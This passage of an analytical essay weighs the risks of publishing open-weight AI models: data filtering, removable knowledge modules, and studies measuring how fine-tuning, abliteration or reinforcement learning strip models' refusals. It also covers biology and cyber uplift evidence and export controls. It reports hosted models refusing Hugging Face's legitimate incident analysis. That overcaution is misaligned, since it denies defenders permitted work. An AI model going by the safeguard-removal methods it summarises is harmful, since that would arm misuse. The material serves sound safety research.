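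The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, hoping to make the facts harder to learn later. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the invented documents taught the models to recognise the topic well enough to guess better.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates curating training data and giving auditors the full weights as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. It says that people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with only dozens of examples, and that no existing method guarantees safety. Several of the institute's researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the institute's praise for data filtering is not an independent judgement.

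### Removable modules

Filtering withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAM. The developer adds extra units to every layer of the network, grouped into one small module for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use all its general knowledge to make predictions, but the training mostly changes the virology module and often leaves the general weights frozen. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module to remove most of that knowledge, or keep it in place for trusted users.

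The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on malicious data to get the knowledge back, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while a model that had been treated after training to remove the knowledge recovered it almost completely.

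GRAM also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no topic labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology text reach the whole model, whereas in GRAM much of what the model learns from such text still ends up in the virology module. This could be an advantage because developers train on far more text than they can label accurately.

The researchers repeated the test on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, the removal left a wider gap with an unrestricted model of the same size, and fine-tuning closed less of that gap. But the larger models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones, so a very large model might be dangerously capable in that subject even after a successful removal.

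GRAM is at an early stage. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a task, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Computer security may be one, since a model that is very good at finding and fixing bugs has much of what it needs to exploit them.

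### A dispute about why filtering works

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the amount of harmful information in a model at release cannot, by itself, guarantee slow relearning. They also construct a simple model that contains no information about a task and learns it in a single step. They therefore dispute the obvious explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* result, that relearning takes a long time because the information is gone.

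The argument relies on the fact that different sets of weights can make a network behave in exactly the same way, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Further training starts from the individual weights, so it can be fast from one set and slow from another. The speed of an attack therefore depends partly on which set the developer used, and anyone who has the weights can convert them to an equivalent set.

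They tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves, using short attacks of 293 steps. The table gives accuracy on biology questions after the attack, averaged over three runs. Rewriting a model left its initial behaviour unchanged and required no new data or training.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
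| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance comes from how the weights were written, and that filtering may add little or none. The table does not fully support this, because the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in the attack but was still six points behind on new questions. With only three runs, that gap could be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that it has disappeared. The attacks were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Some of the improvement could come from better guessing rather than knowledge of biology, since WMDP answers are partly guessable.

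The paper does show that comparing learning speeds gives weak evidence when the attacker can change the speed so easily. It also implies, regardless of the numbers, that a model with broad training in biology may need little extra training for a harmful task, because it can learn much of what it needs from harmless texts. None of this contradicts the claim that the filtered models had less knowledge when the researchers released them.

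### Ignorance is different from good values

Filtering training data makes a published model less dangerous only in the subjects that the developer removed. It does not protect the model's honesty or concern for people from fine-tuning, so someone could train a filtered model to deceive its users as easily as any other. The resulting model might be willing to help with a biological attack but lack the knowledge to do so, yet it could still write a fraudulent email or bully a teenager.

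Some evidence suggests that filtering pretraining data affects a model's knowledge and its behaviour differently. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better. They suggest that a tendency such as rudeness or obedience requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from a little training, whatever it has read before. A laboratory technique consists of many particular facts found in a small set of documents, and if those documents are filtered out, an attacker has to teach the model the facts. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits what Tice and colleagues found, which is that adding documents about well-behaved AI gave no consistent protection against training on bad advice.

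A holder can also put knowledge back by fine-tuning the model on the missing texts or connecting it to a search engine. This takes more work than removing a refusal, because the person has to find and recognise the right material. That may be the hardest part for an amateur. A trained virologist could probably do it, but would have less need of the model.

Knowledge removal therefore does little to weaken the first premise of the argument for central custody, because people can still make altered copies with worse values. It could weaken the second premise, that such copies would do serious harm. If filtering worked at the frontier, a developer could release a model, accept that some people would corrupt it, and still expect the corrupted copies to be of little use for the worst purposes. Filtering would do little to prevent harms that need only general ability.

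### What would show that safeguards can last

The repeated failures support the claim that no current method keeps a model's refusals intact when someone who has the weights is determined to remove them, but they don't prove that no method could. Researchers have worked on the problem for only a few years, mostly with small models, and their methods have improved.

The claim that safeguards cannot last would be disproved if a developer published a capable model and correctly stated what removing its safeguard would cost. If the stated cost were $1 million, independent testers would get the weights, a full description of the safeguard and a large reward for removing it for less by any method, including ones that need no training. The model would have to be as good as its rivals and still allow ordinary fine-tuning. A copy that lost its abilities along with its values would count as a success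 for the developer. If skilled people kept trying for a year or two and nobody produced a capable copy without the safeguard for less than $1 million, the safeguard would have lasted at that cost.

A test of knowledge removal would need an additional comparison. The testers would use the filtered model with whatever documents and search tools they could find, while other people attempted the same tasks with an unfiltered model or no model. The removal would count as lasting if the filtered model, even after tampering, helped little more than the documents alone.

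A mathematical proof could also establish that a safeguard withstands some kinds of attack, up to a point, by showing that any such attack needs at least a certain number of steps. Rosati and colleagues show that such a proof cannot rest only on how much information the weights contain. It would also have to account for how training changes the weights, and they leave open whether anyone could find such a proof.

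How much it must cost to remove the safeguards to deter attackers depends on who the attackers are. A government or wealthy criminal group could afford $1 million and might then publish the altered copy.

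## Whether altered models would do harm that defenders could not offset

Removing a model's safeguards adds nothing to what the model can do, so it matters only if the model already has a dangerous ability. The second premise of the argument for central custody therefore holds only if the altered copy can help with something seriously harmful, the help goes beyond what people can get elsewhere, and defenders cannot offset the harm.

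### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of a release as the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They want an assessment to name the threat and who poses it, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could deal with it, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The harms in those studies may still be real, but the studies did not show that open models had added to them.

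The answer depends heavily on what the altered models are compared with. Suppose criminals would commit 1,000 frauds a year with search engines alone, 1,200 with the open-weight models already in circulation, and 1,210 after a new release. The new release adds 10 frauds a year, and all the open-weight models together add 210. A developer deciding about one model can reasonably use the smaller number, because the older models will stay in circulation whatever it does. Central custody would cover all frontier weights, so its supporters should compare a world where developers keep publishing such weights with one where they stop.

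According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines, and a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, partly because people later fine-tune the model. Kapoor and colleagues say their own method does not weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

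### Dangerous knowledge and willingness to use it

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested the version they are about to publish, with its safeguards on. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, test models before and after removing the safeguards. For each version they calculate

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that TAR's developers also used. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between the two versions' scores.

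For example, a model that answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 66.5%, although the model's knowledge has not changed. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 63 percentage points. If the model had lacked useful knowledge, the same rise in compliance would have made little difference to safety.

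The table shows what happened to five of Meta's Llama 3 models when the researchers fine-tuned them on a small set of harmful examples. The scores come from multiplying the published figures for biology.

| Weights | Accuracy after removal | Compliance | Score | Safety gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% | 32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% | 45 |
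| 8 billion | 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% | 53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% | 49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% | 65 |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion weights because that model complied with 18% of the requests before anyone altered it. Scores after removal rise with each increase in model size, but scores before removal show no such pattern. A developer who tested only the safeguarded versions would therefore have had no warning that the larger ones contained more dangerous knowledge.

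Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5 models showed a similar result. The gap was 41 points for the model with 7 billion weights and about 60 points for those with 32 billion and 72 billion. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had few safeguards to remove. As released, it complied with 74% of the biology requests, and fine-tuning it on harmful examples lowered that to 51%.

The score is a rough substitute for a direct test, which would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and compare its answers with those of experts. The researchers knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They instead used harmless knowledge questions and assumed that a model that answers these correctly would answer dangerous ones equally well. If the model would do worse on the dangerous questions, the score is too high.

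The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores. A model that never refused and guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the longest answer would score higher. So the 1-billion-weight Llama may contain very little knowledge even though it answered 57% of the questions correctly.

The score also depends on how the safety training was removed. After abliteration, the 8-billion-weight Llama scored about 73%, more than the fine-tuned 405-billion-weight model, because it complied with almost every request. Its higher score does not show that it is more dangerous. The toolkit provides good evidence that bigger models have more dangerous knowledge behind their safeguards, but it does not measure how much harm a person could do with that knowledge.

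### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI came closer to such an estimate before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain the model extensively but not build an equivalent from scratch.

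The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it with specialist material and a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking contests, in which the player must break into a practice system or decode a hidden message.

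They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. In further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. It fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but when it ran without its browser, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded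 that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

The training for cybersecurity achieved very little. On contests for professionals, the improvement was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from mismanaging time, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. Removing refusals did not help, because the original model had never refused any of these tests.

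OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model scored about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut. Halving the datasets seems to have had little effect. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered much more strictly.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and several choices in the study affect how far it supports the release. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. For biology, though, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, on the grounds that attackers might get around o3's safeguards. Because real users of o3 face refusals and OpenAI can ban them, an open release would add more risk relative to the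 hosted model than the study suggests.

The result soon became outdated because it compared gpt-oss only with models available in summer 2025. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026. CAISI later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The finding that gpt-oss added little in 2025 therefore doesn't show that these newer models would also add little.

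Wallace and colleagues also warn that if every developer checks only that its new model is not much more dangerous than the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level without any single increase looking alarming. Twenty releases that each raised the total harm by 5% would multiply it by about 2.7. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk too, and they say that even small open-weight models may one day reach the "High" level.

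### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests can't show whether a beginner with a model would succeed at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The providers' separate safety filters were off, which makes the trial somewhat more like using an altered copy.

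The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to establish a clear negative result. The data are compatible with anything from about a quarter as many successes with language models as without them to 2.6 times as many. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

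Other measures suggested a modest benefit. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells (69% against 55%), though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

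The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices may have lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells apparently teaches a beginner things that are hard to put into text. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, so limited access alone probably did not hold people back.

The trial is strong evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could quickly turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about anything else. Participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, which would be an obstacle for a real attacker, or combine the steps into one project. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain much more from a model because they can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against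 treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills keep improving.

### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Even a dangerous capability might do little net harm if it helped defenders as much as attackers. In their July 2026 letter, Nvidia and the other signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to new threats. They expect many teams working with open models to find and fix more flaws than a few companies could, as has happened with open-source software. But they acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace.

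In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei called the opposite at least as likely. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the letter's main example is computer security and Amodei's is biology. Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to hosted models.

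### Software: patches can come quickly

A programmer can often repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, and can send the repair to every user at almost no cost. Defenders can also search their own code before anyone attacks it. If they use the same model as the attackers, they will tend to find many of the same flaws, so defenders who search first remove much of what the attackers would have found.

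Attackers also have an advantage, because they need only one flaw that the defender missed. A patch protects only the people who install it. A large company may take weeks to update all its machines, and some hospital equipment and factory controllers never get updates.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models for automated detection of software flaws as low. They knew of no malicious users who had successfully used open models for this, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Both points look weaker now. According to figures from the developer Z.ai, reported by KrASIA, its open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws in source code, while Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Mythos 5 was still well ahead at building exploits, scoring 78.0% to GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

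Defenders need the ability to find flaws more than the ability to exploit them, so that difference favoured them. Anthropic's tests put GLM-5.3 closer to Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos did so in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours stricter rules, but the same article cites a September report in which CAISI also rated GLM-5.3's ability to automate exploits as similar to Mythos's.

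After Anthropic also abliterated GLM-5.3, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. In computer security, however, people may not need an altered copy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and gpt-oss had accepted all of OpenAI's hacking tests. Many security requests are equally useful for attack and defence, so it is hard to train a model to refuse only the harmful ones. In such cases, the danger comes from publishing a capable model, whether or not anyone alters it.

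As of mid-2026, real attacks lagged behind these tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers could download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, but that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in use were not very good. Attackers wanted to use AI on a massive scale but mostly lacked the skill.

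Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. Two weeks may be enough to find and repair many flaws in well-staffed projects, but it is probably too short for everyone else to install the repairs.

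### A defender who needed open weights

The best evidence for the letter's claim comes from a break-in that AI agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

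The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, no stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company. OpenAI confirms that when the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had already begun to use its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the intrusion.

In this case, open weights helped a defender and the safeguards on hosted models got in the way. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA (*Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*) that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models puts them at a disadvantage. That is especially true during an attack, when a defender can't wait several days for permission.

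But the case supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates of open weights draw from it. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and it might have managed with a hosted one if a provider had approved its staff in advance. OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access programme afterwards. Even with approval, though, using a hosted model would not have kept the data on Hugging Face's own computers. The company, whose business depends on open models, says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted ones. A single incident also can't show whether open weights help more defenders than attackers overall.

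### Vaccines take much longer

Biological defence is far slower than patching software. After a new virus appears, defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture enough of it and distribute it. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval within a year of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer for doses. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take months, and the virus would spread during that time.

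Security and biology also differ in how many defenders need the capability. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so restricting a good security model to a short list of approved users leaves out most defenders. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines, and a provider could plausibly check them one by one. Compared with giving these laboratories controlled access, publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills would therefore help attackers more than defenders. Controlled access might still exclude smaller laboratories and those in poorer countries.

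Open release would also remove the provider's ability to monitor for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. Such monitoring will miss some cases, but nobody can monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer.

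All this makes Amodei's argument stronger than the letter's in biology, provided that a model can substantially help an attacker, which is still uncertain. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 73 of the 77 novices given a stocked laboratory and unfiltered models still failed to complete the main tasks. This gives little support to the idea that attackers lack only information. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the more effective barriers may come after someone obtains the information. If so, society could strengthen those barriers without restricting models.

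### Where the premise is supported

The clearest support comes from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had already produced vast numbers of them. Fine-tuning lets a user target a particular person, and people who know nothing about AI can then use the resulting model. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and saw no easy defence. The harm is serious and defenders have not offset it, but many of these models run on a phone or laptop and are far less advanced than frontier models, so central custody of frontier weights would not stop it.

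The claim that defenders could not offset the harm lacks support for phishing and similar fraud. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it, and Kapoor and colleagues found that past studies had not shown how much open models add to the risk. Since their review in early 2024, fluent models without safeguards have become cheap and easy to get, so fraud may well have grown, but none of the experiments described here measured this.

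The evidence partly supports the premise for cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests, a model with published weights built working exploits nearly as often as one of the strongest hosted models, so the dangerous ability now exists in published weights. But defenders can offset it for software that somebody maintains and updates quickly. The premise is most plausible for equipment that is hard to update, for small organisations without security staff, and in the first weeks after a release, when attackers can use a new model before repairs reach most users.

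No one knows whether altered copies would help someone cause a pandemic. The evidence that they would not concerns novices and models from the summer of 2025. The evidence that they would is mainly from tests of knowledge, which do not predict success in a laboratory very well. If a published model did give a skilled person that ability, altered copies would probably do biological harm that defenders could not offset, because a vaccine could not arrive in time and nobody could withdraw the model. A few altered copies out of a million could then be enough to cause that harm.

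It is also unknown how much harm a copy with corrupted values would do on its own initiative. Kapoor and colleagues excluded AI takeover scenarios from their analysis. OpenAI did not test whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss better at improving itself, because it judged the model far from a dangerous level. Dombrowski and colleagues' score counts only compliance with dangerous requests, so it would not detect a copy that sabotages its user's work.

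## Whether withholding weights would stop them spreading

The third premise of the argument for central custody is that withholding frontier weights would keep dangerous altered copies out of wide circulation. A developer that never publishes a model's weights stops the public from altering that model, unless someone steals the weights. But if another developer publishes an equally capable model, people can remove that model's safeguards instead, and withholding has only delayed the danger.

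Withholding weights can delay proliferation, the spread of capable weights to many independent holders, only until a developer not bound by the policy publishes its own. If one company withholds its weights, a rival can still publish, and a national law doesn't bind foreign developers. Preventing proliferation permanently would require a rule that every capable developer obeyed, including those that become capable later as training gets cheaper.

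### How long the delay is now

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a hosted model and when it appears in an open-weight one. The leading American developers already withhold the weights of their strongest models, so the lag roughly measures what withholding achieves today.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, which put it between two hosted models from the previous November, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Each score is uncertain by several points, so a single comparison like this is approximate.

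The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that the 2025 figures come from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, and that the evidence on longer tasks comes from only a few simulated networks.

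Other measurements give longer lags. In May, the US government's CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The trend also depends on the measure. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

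All these figures depend on some developer choosing to publish its weights. If every developer with a strong model stopped publishing, the lag would grow for as long as none of them resumed.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of one country's restraint

In June 2026 the US government briefly went much further than withholding weights. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day, Lawfare reports, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The release was hardly a response to the order, since Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, but the order had no power to stop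 it.

Moonshot AI opened access to a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and published its 2.8 trillion weights eleven days later. According to National Law Review, K3 was the first Chinese model to take first place on a major coding leaderboard, where it ranked above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. American developers had kept the weights of their best models closed, but people around the world could now download a model that beat theirs on at least one ranking.

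The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and found it still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2. It helped with exploits without refusing. So in July, closed weights were still keeping the strongest hacking ability from spreading. The closed models' lead looked much smaller in August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos in Anthropic's own exploit tests.

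Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for running K3, so most people who want to use it have to go through a company that hosts it.

China may not keep publishing so freely. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring licences to export the weights of large or leading models. One threshold is 2 trillion weights, which K3 exceeds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. Open-source exports could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so the rules might not stop many releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains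 that the rules were still a draft on 20 November, although exporters already had to register.

Some Chinese developers became more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. K3 shows that one country's restraint can fail to stop proliferation, but Chinese developers may not always publish what American ones withhold.

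Chinese developers have commercial reasons to continue releasing weights. ChinaTalk credits open weights with winning them trust and users abroad, at the cost of revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, since developers give away the model and sell the products around it. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that competition also discourages any single developer from showing restraint.

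### Capabilities spread without the original weights

A rival with data, skilled staff and a great many chips can train an equivalent model without anything from the first developer. It can also save effort through distillation, by sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Distillation works through an ordinary hosted service, so a custodian that secures the weights but sells access does not prevent it. The rival then decides what safety training to add and whether to publish the model.

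Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI linked a similar effort partly to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both the American developers and Moonshot have a commercial interest in their claims.

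Distillation is also a common technique. CEPA reports that Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful misappropriation, which they wanted handled through targeted legal and commercial rules. A provider can ban accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but a careful rival can spread its requests over many accounts. Offering a model only to a short list of approved organisations, as Anthropic has done with Mythos Preview, makes distillation much harder but shuts out nearly everyone who would have used the model legitimately.

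### Chips and hosting

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Copying a file takes almost no effort, so controls on the file are likely to work poorly. Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be porous, and notes that the Biden administration's controls on weights covered only closed ones. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which are physical goods that few companies can make.

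Controls on chips seem to be having some effect. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule. One source in the report thought the rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. These are predictions from unnamed sources, but if they are roughly right, chip controls could delay Chinese developers more than American developers do by keeping their weights closed.

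Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation would have an effect sooner than limits on remote computing, because it hampers the post-training of smaller updates, while the limits would mostly affect the pretraining of new flagship models. He expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the pressure could make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign supplies over time. Several developers are already adapting their training to Huawei's chips, though it is still unclear whether the chips can sustain long training runs.

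Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical. It says that smuggling has undermined chip controls and that AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. American policy has also been inconsistent. Commey notes that in January 2026 the US eased its licensing policy for chip exports to China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Chip controls also affect only future models, because a developer can publish a model it has already trained regardless of its chip supply.

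After a model's weights are published, a government could still require hosting companies to check customers or refuse to serve altered copies, since few people can run a model as large as K3 themselves. This would probably deter casual misuse. It would do much less against a criminal group that rents servers in another country, and nothing against someone running a small model on a laptop. Amodei made a related point about banning Chinese open models in the United States, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*).

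### Who has to wait

Delay is useful only if it holds back attackers more than defenders. Commey built a mathematical model of this problem to compare four policies: keeping a language model hosted, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions.

The calculation involves three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model. They may distil the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries mostly misuse whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many separate security teams and software maintainers, often with little money.

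Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute. If that rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt).

Publication gives everyone access immediately, so it also raises a group's chance of having the capability at time t by this amount. The table applies the formula to one year, using Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. It assumes that opportunistic adversaries never find a substitute by themselves.

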